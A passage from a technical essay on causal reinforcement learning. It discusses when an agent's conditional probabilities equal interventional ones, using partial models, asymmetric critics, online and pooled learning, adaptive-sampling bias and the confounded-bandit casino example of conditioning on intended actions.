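Replacing the conditional probability with the interventional one gives 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running. These values are correct for plans fixed in advance, but they miss the 0.5 available to an agent that looks at the bear before deciding. To evaluate that agent, the model has to represent an intervention on the policy, which replaces the agent's rule for responding to what it observes.

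#### The correction

Rezende and colleagues' solution requires access to the agent's program. They pick a variable z, computed between the agent's internal state and its action, through which the state has all its influence on the action. The agent records z along with the action. The model learns to predict z at each step and takes it as an input for later predictions. Because z is a parent of the action and blocks the back-door path, the model can omit everything else in the observation.

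They consider three main choices for z. The agent's entire internal state is informative but hard to predict. The probabilities that the policy assigns to each action are more compact. The intended action, which the agent selected before any random exploration replaced it, is the most compact, but this choice needs exploration to provide overlap.

With the intended action as z, the bear example comes out right. Take an agent that always intends the correct response but sometimes acts at random. The model learns that after entering the forest the agent intends to hug half the time. It also learns four average rewards:

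| | Hugs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to hug (teddy) | 1 | 0 |
| Intended to run (grizzly) | −0.5 | 0 |

To simulate a new policy, the planner samples an intention from the model, lets the policy choose an action given that intention, and records the reward. Always hugging gives 0.25 and following the intention gives 0.5. Both are less than the 0.6 from staying at home, so the planner stays at home.

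The corrected model can evaluate only policies that depend on the start state, the actions so far and the recorded values of z. If the original agent ignored the bear, its intentions carry no information about bears, and the best policy the planner can find in the forest is always to hug, for an expected reward of 0.25. The model is correct about the policies it can evaluate, but it cannot evaluate the better policy, which depends on the bear. A model that generates every observation in full avoids both this restriction and confounding, but it requires the extra computation that partial models were meant to avoid. The correction also covers only changes of policy, so a change in the environment, such as more grizzlies, could still make the predictions wrong.

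#### The experiments

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest without the option of staying at home, and calculated what each kind of model would learn from perfect data. The corrected model's best plan was always worth at least as much as the original policy, and the agent could always achieve that value in the real environment. The uncorrected model's estimates were too high when the original policy was good and too low when it was bad. A bad policy is still useful to the corrected model, because a planner can do the opposite of what the agent intended.

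They also trained policies entirely inside learned models. The data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and then chose correctly with probability 0.9. By the formula above, an uncorrected model should predict a reward of 0.85 for visiting and hugging. Across 50 runs, the uncorrected model predicted a reward above 0.6 for the policy trained in it, but that policy earned less. The policy trained in the corrected model earned the optimal reward, which the model predicted accurately.

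The problem was milder when they planned in the style of MuZero, a program that masters board games and Atari games by searching with a learned partial model. They attribute this partly to the model's correct estimate of value after the first action. The agent chose that action in the start state, which the model conditions on, so the model isn't missing any information until the second action. Search methods that rely more on this first estimate are less affected.

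Two larger tests gave similar results. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, all the models learned from the same pretrained policy, and planning with the uncorrected model led to visibly lower reward. In a three-dimensional T-maze with food placed at random on one side, the corrected model generated food at the end of about half its simulated runs, as it should, while the uncorrected model did so too often. Both environments are still simple, but the Pac-Man result is the better evidence that the problem matters outside examples built to show it.

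### Critics that receive less or more than the policy

Many reinforcement learning systems train an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates values used to improve the policy. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so engineers who train a robot in simulation can give the critic the true state of the simulated world, even though the robot will have only a camera. This is called asymmetric training, and it raises the question of what the critic must condition on if the actor has a memory.

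Conditioning on the true state blocks confounding for a single step, because the state contains every cause of the next reward apart from the action. But an action value also depends on later actions, and the actor's memory influences both those and the present action, so memory can still confound the estimate.

Consider a maze with two junctions, where the same side is correct at both and the agent gets no feedback until the end. In half of the runs, the agent has seen a cue and turns correctly at both junctions. In the other half, it chooses each turn by a fair coin toss. Suppose left is correct and the critic is given this information. Of the runs in which the agent turns left first, 2/3 are runs with the cue, so the second turn is correct in 5/6 of them. When the agent turns right first, it has never seen the cue, and the second turn is correct in 1/2 of the runs. If we impose the first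 turn, the second is correct in 3/4 of the runs, whichever first turn we impose. A critic that is given the complete state but not the agent's memory would therefore estimate an effect of the first turn on the second that does not exist.

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analyses state-only critics without using causal terms. It proves that for a policy with memory, a single value for each state is generally not well defined, because it would average over the histories that could have led to the state, and the mix of those histories changes over time. Where the value is well defined, it is still generally biased. Two histories can leave the agent with the same belief about the state but lead it to act differently. Their true values then differ, but the average of the state values under that belief is the same for both.

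The proposed remedy is a critic that receives both the history and the state, because the agent's behavior depends on the history and the environment's behavior depends on the state. Averaged over the states possible given a history, this critic's values equal the value of that history, so adding the state introduces no bias. In eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs per method, the state-only critic was competitive in one. In both versions of a task called Heaven-Hell, only the critic with both inputs led to a solution. In this task, the agent must visit a priest to learn which branch to take at a fork. The state-only critic gave the same value to an agent at the fork whether or not it had visited the priest, so training did little to encourage the visit.

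*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) later analysed how fast such methods converge when the critic is a linear function of its inputs. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) proved that the critic can use the state and the actor's memory instead of the full history, which reduces computation. This holds even if the memory has discarded most of what happened, because the discarded part can no longer influence any action. The critic still needs the state because histories that leave the same memory can lead to different states with different expected returns.

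Louette and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another drone, with 20 runs per critic in each of two arenas. The critic with state and memory did at least as well as one that learned its own summary of the history, and it learned faster. It did slightly better than the state-only critic in the arena where a wall could hide the target, but the state-only critic did about as well in the open arena, so the bias can be small in practice when little is hidden.

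Louette and colleagues also tried a critic that received the state, the current camera image and the previous action, but it never led to a useful policy. They take this as confirmation that the critic needs the memory. But the state-only critic learned well in the same arenas with strictly less information, so a lack of information cannot explain the failure.

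## Does learning online guarantee the equality?

The T-maze agent learned from its own turns but still misjudged them because its estimates left out the cue. Schulte and Poupart's 2024 argument that conditional probabilities are causal in online learning therefore needs an assumption about what the learner conditions on.

### The four-step argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An online learner runs the behaviour policy itself.
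2. The behaviour policy and the learned policy therefore use the same observation signal.
3. The learner therefore observes every cause of the actions in its data.
4. By the lemma on action-sufficient sets, the conditional and interventional probabilities coincide.

Schulte and Poupart call two policies observation-equivalent if they share an observation signal, as in step 2, even if the policies themselves differ. For example, an agent might act at random a tenth of the time and otherwise follow its current best policy. It gathers data with one policy and evaluates another, but both respond to the same observations. So the argument also covers off-policy learning, as long as it is online.

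The athlete and the coach are not observation-equivalent, because only the athlete knows her health. Human drivers and a program that learns from drone footage of them are not observation-equivalent either, because the drivers brake when they see the tail light of the car in front, and the footage does not show tail lights. If the program learned by driving a car itself, the tail light would be part of its own signal.

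Schulte and Poupart's slides list two other conditions that give observation-equivalence. One is on-policy learning, where the two policies are the same. The other is complete observability, where nothing is hidden from the learner, as in their example of the Go program AlphaGo. They conclude that the probabilities diverge in offline, off-policy learning with partial observability. The probabilities may still coincide in that setting, since a hidden cause of the action may have no connection with the reward.

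Learning on-policy does not guarantee the equality if the data omit what the agent observed. For example, an analyst might evaluate a team's habit from records of its own matches that omit the players' health, which the players can observe. The analyst can then correctly estimate how often the team scores with its present habit, but not how often a shot would go in if the players were ordered to take it.

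Complete observability has to include the habits of other players. A Go board shows the whole position but nothing about the opponent. Suppose an opening wins 70% of games against half of all opponents and 30% against the rest, and a player who knows his opponents uses it only against the first half. The opening wins 70% of his recorded games, but it would win only 50% for someone who used it against everybody.

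*Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Briglia, 2026) cites the 2024 argument but limits it more narrowly, listing partial observability, distribution shift, off-policy data and multi-agent interaction as regimes where the causal assumptions behind reinforcement learning fail. By the four-step argument, partial observability and off-policy data do not break the equality on their own, because an agent that explores online with only a partial view of its environment still knows what information it acted on. Distribution shift is a separate problem, because a probability can be causal in the environment where the agent learned it and wrong in the next one.

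Briglia's experiments also show that causal models can help for reasons other than confounding. He let online learners query a causal model of states, actions and rewards, and used the answers to rule out risky or low-value actions. The learners then needed substantially less experience. If the recorded state contained everything the policy used, the interventional queries had the same answers as conditional ones, so the gain must have come from something other than correcting for confounding, such as ruling out bad actions early. When several agents each learned such a model from their own local data, the gains shrank in strongly cooperative tasks. Briglia expected this because each agent's model ignored the influence of the others.

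### From "online" to "executable"

The 2024 paper already defined executable policies, but its main claim was about online learning, and the slides still rely on observation-equivalence. In 2025, Schulte and Poupart made executability the main condition and required the learner's signal to comprise "all observations used by the behavioral policy".

The new condition matches the lemma's requirement. It lets the learner see more than the agent that acted, whereas observation-equivalence requires the two signals to be the same. Suppose an analyst can see the goalkeeper's fitness as well as everything the athlete sees. Her estimates are causal because she observes all the causes of the shot, even though she and the athlete are not observation-equivalent.

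Offline learning can also qualify. If a program that recommends films records all the inputs it used for each recommendation, someone else can later learn from its log without confounding. The abstract's first example of a setting that does not qualify is limited to offline learning "with a partially observable state space", and its second is imitation of a demonstrator who observes more than the imitator.

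The claim about online learning is also narrower. The abstract lists on-policy learning and "online exploration", and specifies that the learning agent itself explores using a behaviour policy. A system that updates its estimates in real time while somebody else makes some of the decisions does not clearly fit this description.

Whether a policy is "executable" here depends on what the agent knows, not on its skill. A coach who can't skate could still execute the athlete's policy if he knew her health and location, because he would know when to call for a shot.

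### Deploying a policy as an intervention

Bareinboim and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They describe an online learner as deploying policies in the environment and observing what follows. They call this "doing", and distinguish it from "seeing", in which an agent passively watches the environment or other agents.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) formally defines the operation do(π). The paper's model of the environment includes the mechanisms that would normally determine each action, such as a physician's usual prescribing habits. The operation replaces these mechanisms with a policy π, which chooses each action based on a specified set of observations S. Hidden causes that acted through the old mechanisms no longer directly influence the action, so the arrows from them to the action are removed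 from the causal graph.

Their example is treating alcohol dependence. A physician who knows a patient's condition can prescribe medication, behavioural therapy or both, and wants to maximise days of abstinence. Hidden factors link medication, therapy and abstinence. If the physician's policy sets only the medication, based on the patient's condition, the hidden links to medication disappear, but the one between therapy and abstinence remains because therapy still has its usual causes. Online learning therefore removes confounding only for the actions that the learner controls. If more motivated patients tend both to seek therapy and to drink less, therapy will look more effective in the physician's records than it is, even though the records come from her own policy.

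For those actions, the two accounts agree. Once the policy is in place, S contains every cause of the action apart from the policy's own randomisation. The lemma then gives

P(Y | S=s, A=a, do(π)) = P(Y | S=s, do(A=a)),

provided that the policy sometimes takes action a in situation s and that the action does not affect S. The left side is a conditional probability in the learner's own data, and the right side is the effect of the action.

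The accounts start from different assumptions. Schulte and Poupart treat the agent's decision as an ordinary event with causes, and prove that observing those causes is enough to guarantee the equality. Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the policy has replaced all other causes of the action. That makes the average reward under a deployed policy causal by definition, whatever the learner records, but finding the effect of a single action still requires conditioning on S. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is suitably cautious in stating that agents can "sometimes" directly estimate the causal effect of the interventions their policy specifies.

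Neither account guarantees that a real system meets its assumptions. The learner may not control every action, its records may omit an input, its random choices may affect something besides its actions, or its policy may change along with the environment.

### When someone else chooses some of the actions

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crossing 1,000 times. On 100 of those times, a cyclist that its sensors can't detect is approaching. The robot explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. A remote operator sees the cyclists and takes over in 45 of the 50 cases where the robot sets off towards one. The other 5 end in collisions.

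If the log records a takeover as a decision to wait, it contains 455 crossings and 5 collisions, a rate of 1.1%. A robot made to cross every time, with no operator, would collide 10% of the time. The cyclist is a confounder because he affects both the recorded action, through the operator, and the outcome. The robot learned online in the everyday sense, but the behaviour policy combined its program with the operator's judgement. The robot could not execute that combined policy, so the 2025 condition correctly excludes this case.

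The robot could instead record its own commands. It gave the command to cross 500 times, with 5 collisions, a rate of 1%. Because a coin chose the commands, this is a correct causal estimate of the effect of giving the command while an operator is watching. Similarly, a randomized trial in which patients may refuse the drug measures the effect of offering it. If the robot also counts each takeover as a failure, it gets 50 failures from 500 commands, or 10%. That matches the collision rate without an operator as long as every takeover was necessary.

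Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Causal Imitation Learning*, distinguish two kinds of hidden confounder in demonstrations: variables that the expert observes and acts on, and noise hidden from both the expert and the learner. The cyclist is the first kind of confounder, and the operator is the expert. Unlike the demonstrations in that paper, the robot's log mixes the expert's decisions with the robot's own.

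Starting an online learner on someone else's data creates a similar mixture. Suppose the hockey coach begins with records of 1,000 shots that players chose to take near the goal, 500 of which scored. He then orders 1,000 shots and sees 250 goals. His pooled estimate is 750/2,000, or 0.375, but the correct value is 0.25. He would have to order 24,000 shots in total to reduce the error to 0.01, whereas discarding the old records would remove the bias at once. Bareinboim and colleagues treat moving from offline to online learning as a separate task and develop a procedure for transferring observational data that is robust to confounding. In their slides, Schulte and Poupart call the hybrid setting an especially exciting prospect for future work.

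### Records that leave out an input

Even a learner that makes all its own decisions may estimate probabilities from less information than it had when it acted. This caused the failures in the T-maze and in the partial models of the bear example. Ordinary engineering choices can cause the same problem, as when a robot steers using a full camera image but stores only a compressed one, or a recommendation program uses the time of day but doesn't log it.

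If a value table groups several situations together and the agent chooses actions using only the group, the group contains all the information behind its choices, so the estimates are causal averages over the situations in it. But the estimates become confounded if the policy distinguishes situations that the table groups together and those situations also differ in their rewards.

Engineers can test a log for omissions because they have the program. They can store the probability the policy gave each action and later recompute it from the logged inputs alone. If the two numbers differ, the log lacks something that affected the decision. They cannot run this check on a person, who may not know what moved her to act.

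### Random choices that affect something else

Step 3 of the argument ignores the hidden noise behind an exploring agent's random choices. This is harmless as long as the noise affects only the action, which in practice depends on how programmers generate random numbers.

Suppose two robots can move a heavy box only by pushing at the same time. Each explores by pushing half the time, but their random number generators start from the same seed, so they always push together. In each robot's experience, the box moves whenever it pushes, so the conditional probability is 1. If someone made one robot push regardless of its random number, the other would still push only half the time, so the interventional probability is 1/2. The two probabilities differ because the random number is a common cause of both robots' actions.

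This also happens in simulation if the program uses the same random draw to choose the agent's action and to determine what the environment does next. Two separate draws from a good generator avoid this problem. An action and its outcome could also share a cause if a predictor forecasts the agent's choice from a copy of its program.

### Pooled data from a changing policy

A learner's policy changes as it learns, so its data normally come from many policies. Pooling these data is often legitimate. For each mechanism, for example, Zhang and Bareinboim's algorithm combines counts from every earlier policy that is informative about it, including policies that controlled different actions. In each round, it deploys the policy that would do best in the most favourable model still compatible with those counts. They prove that its average loss per round, compared with always using the best policy,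 tends to zero if the environment has the same mechanisms in every round.

Now suppose the environment changes. An agent makes 1,000 decisions between actions A and B, and then another 1,000. Both actions succeed with probability 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second. The agent chooses A 90% of the time in the first half and B 90% of the time in the second. If every frequency equals its expected value, the results are:

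| | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 |
| Second half | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 |
| Pooled | 260 of 1,000 | 740 of 1,000 |

The pooled estimates are 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B, although the two actions are equally good throughout. Imposing either action on all 2,000 occasions would give a success rate of 0.5. Time is the confounder because it affects both the policy and the rewards.

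The false difference can also reverse the ranking. If A succeeded with probability 0.3 in the first half and 0.9 in the second, 0.1 higher than B in each, its pooled estimate would be 0.36, and B would still appear about twice as good.

An agent can produce these numbers through ordinary learning. Suppose that after the first half it tries each action 100 times. A's average rises from 0.2 to 0.26, while B's rises to 0.5 because it includes fewer earlier failures. The agent then rates B higher and chooses it for the remaining 800 decisions, which gives the totals in the table.

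This example is a problem for the four-step argument because the first two steps hold. The agent ran every version of its policy, and all the versions used the same observation signal, which was empty. But the policy version is also a cause of the action, and the signal did not include it. In an unchanging environment without persistent hidden variables, the version would be harmless noise because it gives no further information about the reward, but here it shows which half the decision belongs to.

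### Adding the missing variable

A defender of the argument can reply that the learner should also condition on whatever is missing. If the agent in the last example separates the two halves, it gets 0.2 for both actions in the first half and 0.8 for both in the second. It could also condition on the policy version, which identifies the half.

Adaptive Agents' *third person* makes this point more generally when discussing learning from demonstrations. If a confounder is a deterministic function of the learner's observed context, the conditional and interventional probabilities given that context are equal, so the learner can treat the actions it watches like its own. For example, the bandages showed which hockey players were injured.

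The reply works well for inputs, memory and policy versions, because a program can store them. It works less well in the other cases:

- The robots could record their shared random number, but each always pushes when the number tells it to and never otherwise. They would have no data on pushing alone. Separate random numbers would solve the problem, whereas better records would not.
- In an environment that changes continuously, each moment occurs only once. The learner has to group moments into periods and assume that little changes within each.
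- The delivery robot can't condition on a cyclist it never detects. It can only record that the operator took over.

If the learner stored its action probabilities, it could weight each success by one over the probability of the action taken, instead of dividing the data into periods. In the pooled example, A's 180 early successes count as 180/0.9 = 200 and its 80 late ones as 80/0.1 = 800. Dividing their sum, 1,000, by the 2,000 decisions gives 0.5, and the same calculation for B also gives 0.5. This is the correct average over both halves, but an agent choosing its next action would do better to use the current rate of 0.8.

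Schulte and Poupart's formal definition of executability detects these failures if we apply it to the pooled data. Knowing which half a decision belongs to helps predict the action, unless the agent's recorded history includes everything it has experienced since it began learning. Conditioning on that entire history would make the conditional and causal probabilities equal, but no such history would ever recur, so the agent could not estimate the probabilities by counting.

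Online learning alone does not guarantee that the conditional and causal probabilities are equal. The learner is unusually well placed to satisfy the condition for equality, because the causes of its actions pass through a program that its designers can inspect. The designers still have to ensure that the estimates account for those causes.

### Correct probabilities and inaccurate estimates

Even when the conditional and causal probabilities are equal, estimates from limited data can be inaccurate. When an agent uses early results to decide what to try next, its averages can be biased without any confounding.

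This is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and the situation never changes. Suppose 1,000 separate agents try an option that succeeds half the time. An agent that fails on its first try gives up on the option, and one that succeeds tries once more. Their records are:

| Results | Agents | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 500 | 0 |
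| Success, then failure | 250 | 0.5 |
| Two successes | 250 | 1 |

The mean of the agents' averages is 0.375, so their estimates are too low on average. Yet all the agents together have 750 successes from 1,500 tries, which is exactly 1/2, so the conditional probability of success equals the causal one. The bias arises because agents with bad luck stop collecting data, while agents with good luck continue and correct their estimates downwards.

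Longer experiments don't necessarily help. If the agents that succeed at first make 100 tries in total, their averages approach 1/2, but the other agents remain at 0, and the overall mean falls to about 0.25. The error also affects decisions. If the alternative were known to succeed 40% of the time, half the agents would permanently abandon the better option.

Nie and co-authors proved in 2018 that averages have this downward bias under fairly natural rules for collecting data, roughly those that give more trials to options that look promising. They also proposed a correction. One common way to correct adaptive data uses the same weighting as before, and it requires some exploration. Suppose an agent that fails on its first try makes a second with probability 0.1, and a success on that second try counts as 10. If each agent averages its first result with its weighted second result, counting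 a second try it did not make as zero, the mean across agents is exactly 0.5.

Weighting makes the estimates noisier. An agent that fails, tries again and succeeds would estimate the success rate at 5, although a probability can't exceed 1. Capping the weight at 5 lowers this estimate to 2.5, but it also lowers the mean estimate across agents to about 0.44. That is still closer to the true rate than the 0.39 that unweighted averages would give with the same exploration.

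Picking the option with the highest average introduces an error in the opposite direction. If an agent tries two such options once each, at least one succeeds three times out of four. The higher of the two averages therefore has an expected value of 0.75, even though both options are worth 0.5.

More data removes these errors if the agent keeps trying every option, because each average then converges to the true success rate. But in the pooled example, ten times as many decisions in each half would still give 0.26 and 0.74.

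## Counterfactual questions and the agent's own intentions

An interventional probability is the probability of an outcome if an agent takes a given action. A counterfactual probability is how likely an outcome would have been if the agent had acted differently, given what it actually did or was about to do. Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. A what-if counterfactual takes into account the action taken but not its result. For example, after a player passes, her coach might wonder whether a shot would have gone in. A hindsight counterfactual also takes the result into account, as when the coach knows that the team scored a moment after the pass and wonders whether the player would have scored by shooting immediately.

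### Three steps to a counterfactual

Answering a counterfactual question requires knowing which hidden circumstances the imagined case shares with the actual one. A structural causal model provides this information. All the randomness in the model comes from its source variables, which have no parents and follow a probability distribution. Every other variable is a deterministic function of its parents, so the values of the source variables determine the rest.

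In the hockey example, the source variables are the player's health, how close she is to the goal, and the goalkeeper's fitness. The functions are the rules for shooting and scoring.

Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Update the probabilities of the source variables, given everything observed in the actual case.
2. Intervene by deleting the arrows into the action and setting it to the alternative.
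3. Predict the outcome from the altered model and the updated probabilities.

The first step in answering a counterfactual question, which causal theorists call abduction, is the same kind of calculation as an agent's belief update. It uses what happened in the actual case to update beliefs about hidden causes, and those beliefs are then applied to the imagined case.

### What-if counterfactuals

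Suppose a coach who can't see health watches a player near the goal who does not shoot. A healthy player would have shot, so the update gives this one a probability of 0 of being healthy, while the goalkeeper's fitness stays at 1/2. The coach then imagines a shot. An injured player never scores, so the what-if probability of a goal is 0. Schulte and Poupart compare this value with the other two, and with a variant in which health affects the decision to shoot but not the chance of scoring:

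| What health affects | P(goal \| close, shot) | P(goal \| close, do(shot)) | What if a player who did not shoot had shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting and scoring | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shooting only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The interventional value in the first row is the average of the other two, because half of the players near the goal shoot and half do not.

If the observation set is action-sufficient and contains no effects of the action, the what-if probability equals both the conditional and the interventional probability. Someone who already knows every cause of the action except noise learns only about that noise from seeing which action the agent took. The noise affects nothing else, so updating on the action, the first step of the calculation, changes no belief that matters for the outcome. The what-if probability therefore equals the interventional probability, which equals the conditional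 one by the lemma on action-sufficient sets.

An ordinary reinforcement learner relies on this whenever it improves its policy. If its policy is to pass, it needs to know what would happen if it shot instead, and it can get this from its action values without a structural model. Both the result and the failure extend to sequences of decisions. The coach who orders a shot half the time expected 1/6 of a goal from a player near the goal. If he first sees her decline to shoot, the correct value of his rule falls to 0.

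### Hindsight counterfactuals

Action sufficiency does not have the same effect on hindsight. A healthy player near the goal, who can observe everything that influences her decision, gives her shot a probability of 1/2. If she shoots and scores, the goalkeeper must have been unfit, so the probability that a shot in that situation goes in rises to 1. That case is trivial, because the imagined action is the one she took. Schulte and Poupart give a more interesting one, in which the player does not shoot and her team scores at the next step. The goal again reveals an unfit goalkeeper, so an earlier shot would have gone in. (The example needs a player who sometimes passes, perhaps to explore, because under the original rule the first step would divide by zero.)

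Hindsight also changes the value of the alternatives. For a healthy player, not shooting is normally worth 1/4, because her team keeps the ball half the time and she then scores half the time. Given that the goalkeeper is unfit, not shooting is worth 1/2.

More online data would not in general reveal these probabilities. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with or without a pill. The pill may do nothing, with recovery depending only on each patient's constitution. Or half the patients may recover only with the pill and the other half only without it. Randomised trials that give each patient one treatment cannot distinguish these cases. But a patient who took the pill and recovered would certainly have recovered without it in the first case, and certainly not in the second. Schulte and Poupart can compute their hindsight values because they wrote the scoring function.

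The agent does not know the outcome when it has to choose, and Schulte and Poupart concede in their slides that it is therefore unclear how hindsight counterfactuals would be useful. If the player will face the same goalkeeper again, she can use what she learned from the goal, but an ordinary belief update already lets her do that.

Schulte and Poupart mainly suggest using hindsight to generate extra training data. After seeing a transition from one state to the next, a program with a causal model can add the transition that another action would have produced under the same hidden conditions. They report that Sun and co-authors (2024) did this and found that it sped up the learning of an optimal policy. Schulte and Poupart consider two extensions still open: generating counterfactual sequences longer than one step, and generating counterfactual rewards as well as states.

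Adding imagined rewards to the data can distort a program's estimates. Suppose a healthy player passes near the goal 1,000 times. Her team keeps the ball 500 times, and each time she then shoots, scoring 250 goals in all. Each shot reveals the goalkeeper's fitness, so a program could add 500 imagined earlier shots to the data, 250 of them goals, for a correct success rate of 1/2. If it added an imagined shot only where it had seen a goal, as in Schulte and Poupart's example, the rate would be 1. Even the full 500 are not independent evidence, because they involve the same goalkeepers as the real shots.

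Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to make such inferences without being given the three steps. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on many small causal problems, each ending in a quiz where the agent had to pick the variable with the highest value. Agents trained on counterfactual questions earned more than agents trained on interventional ones, but only where the hidden noise determined which variable was highest, which is where the first step of the calculation should help. Agents that chose their own interventions before the quiz also did better than those with random interventions.

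### The gambler

An agent can ask a what-if question before it acts, by treating the action it is about to take as evidence. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino where this pays. Gamblers choose between two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. Unknown to the gamblers, their drunkenness and the lights together determine which machine attracts them. The casino does know this, and its machines detect drunkenness and adjust their chances of paying out:

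| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Payout on machine 1 | Payout on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so inspectors run a randomised trial, assigning gamblers to machines by coin toss. Each machine then pays out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and the casino passes. A gambler who always plays the machine she is not inclined to play wins with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45. Knowing about the lights, the drink and the whole table would not improve her chances, because she already gets the higher payout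 in every row.

(The 2026 survey by Bareinboim and colleagues retells the example and derives the same 0.45. One sentence there puts the payout from always playing a given machine at 0.15, but the survey's own table has the correct 0.30.)

### Conditioning on the intended action

The usual rule for a bandit problem is to choose the action a with the highest E(Y | do(a)), which is 0.30 for both machines. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent should notice the action x it is about to take, pause, and choose the a that maximises

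E(Y_a | X = x),

where Y_a is the reward it would get from a. This is a what-if counterfactual, with the intended action in place of the action taken. For a gambler inclined towards machine 1, the value is 0.15 for machine 1 and 0.45 for machine 2.

She can estimate the first number by watching other gamblers, because those who play the machine they prefer show what following the inclination pays. With only two machines, she can work out the second from the randomised trial. Half the gamblers prefer each machine, so the trial's average for machine 2 must satisfy

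0.30 = 1/2 × 0.15 + 1/2 × E(Y₂ | X = 1),

which gives 0.45. With three machines, the same equation would have two unknowns. The agent can then randomise within each intention: it records what it was about to do, plays a random machine, and keeps separate averages for each pair of intended and actual choices.

A learner that ignores its inclinations has correct interventional averages but still wins only 0.30. The averages are correct because its choices depend only on past results and deliberate randomness, so no hidden cause confounds them. But each machine's average mixes gamblers who would win 0.15 on it with gamblers who would win 0.45. That average is the best guide for a gambler who knows nothing about which group she is in, but her inclination reveals her group.

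An agent's inclination can help in choosing an action. Suppose the hockey coach has an alternative play that succeeds 30% of the time whatever the player's health. If he considers only the interventional averages, 0.25 for a shot and 0.30 for the alternative, he always orders the alternative. If he first asks the player whether she would shoot, he can let her shoot when she says yes and order the alternative when she says no, for an average success rate of 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

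In both examples the inclination has to keep its original causes. If the gambler grew used to the new rule and began to feel drawn to the machine it recommends, going against that feeling would return her to 0.15.

A reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* for the machine learning conference NIPS objected that if the player can observe her intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the agent receives some information before each choice, and standard algorithms for this already exist. In their reply, published with the reviews, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl largely agreed and called conditioning on the intention the essence of their proposal. They defended the distinction between intended and executed actions as new to the bandit literature, and pointed out that it lets an agent use records of other people's unforced choices.

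The objection seems right about the mathematics. Once the agent records its intention and lets its final choice depend only on that record and on fresh randomness, the record is action-sufficient. The counterfactual E(Y_a | X = x) is then an ordinary conditional average in the agent's own data.

### What the experiments measured

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated three learners based on Thompson sampling, which chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best, given the evidence so far. The first learner ignored its inclination. The second treated it as context, and the third did the same but also started with data on the payouts of gamblers who followed their inclinations. They ran each simulation 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run. Regret is the total reward lost compared with a player who sees the lights and the drunkenness and always picks the better machine.

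| Learner | Regret in the casino above | Regret with a second payout table |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses it as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also starts from others' results | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure matches an expected loss of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 per round over 1,000 rounds. In the second payout table, gamblers who choose machine 1 win more often than those who choose machine 2 (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 pays slightly more in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). Going against one's inclination is again the best policy, at 0.45.

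Most of the improvement came from using the inclination at all, which an ordinary contextual algorithm can do. The comparison between the last two learners is less even because only one used the records of other gamblers, and a reviewer questioned this. Both payout tables also reward acting against one's inclination. The simulations therefore show that the method works where inclinations are informative, but not how often they are.

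### Later work on counterfactual policies

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their survey that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it. This holds because a policy that receives the intention can disregard it. If no hidden variable affects both the action and the reward, the intention carries no useful information, so the two policies do equally well.

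Knowing the agent's intention does not always help, even when there is hidden confounding. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use a clinic as an example of confounding. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover on either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. If half of the younger patients would recover on treatment 0 and a quarter on treatment 1, the records show recovery rates of 0 for treatment 0 and 0.25 for treatment 1, although a randomised trial would find 0.4 and 0.2. But treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 whichever treatment the doctor intended, so a policy that uses the intention achieves a recovery rate of 0.4, the same as always giving treatment 0.

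The theorem also compares only the best policies, not the effort needed to find them. With ten machines, a learner that uses its intention has to estimate 100 averages instead of 10. If the intention turns out to be irrelevant, the extra effort doesn't lead to a better policy.

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) treats the agent's inclination as an input to the policy and extends the method to sequences of actions. It also gives conditions on the causal graph under which the two kinds of policy are equally good. The 2026 survey extends the dominance theorem to Markov decision processes with hidden confounders. The agent's state at each step includes its intended action, so standard planning methods apply.

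Park and Lee consider a wider range of counterfactual actions. In some systems, an experimenter can give different mechanisms different values of the same input. Park and Lee require a list of what the experimenter can do, because a counterfactual may be mathematically well defined but impossible to carry out. Their algorithms then discard actions that are redundant or never better than another, while keeping at least one optimal action.

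### Can a program be opaque to itself?

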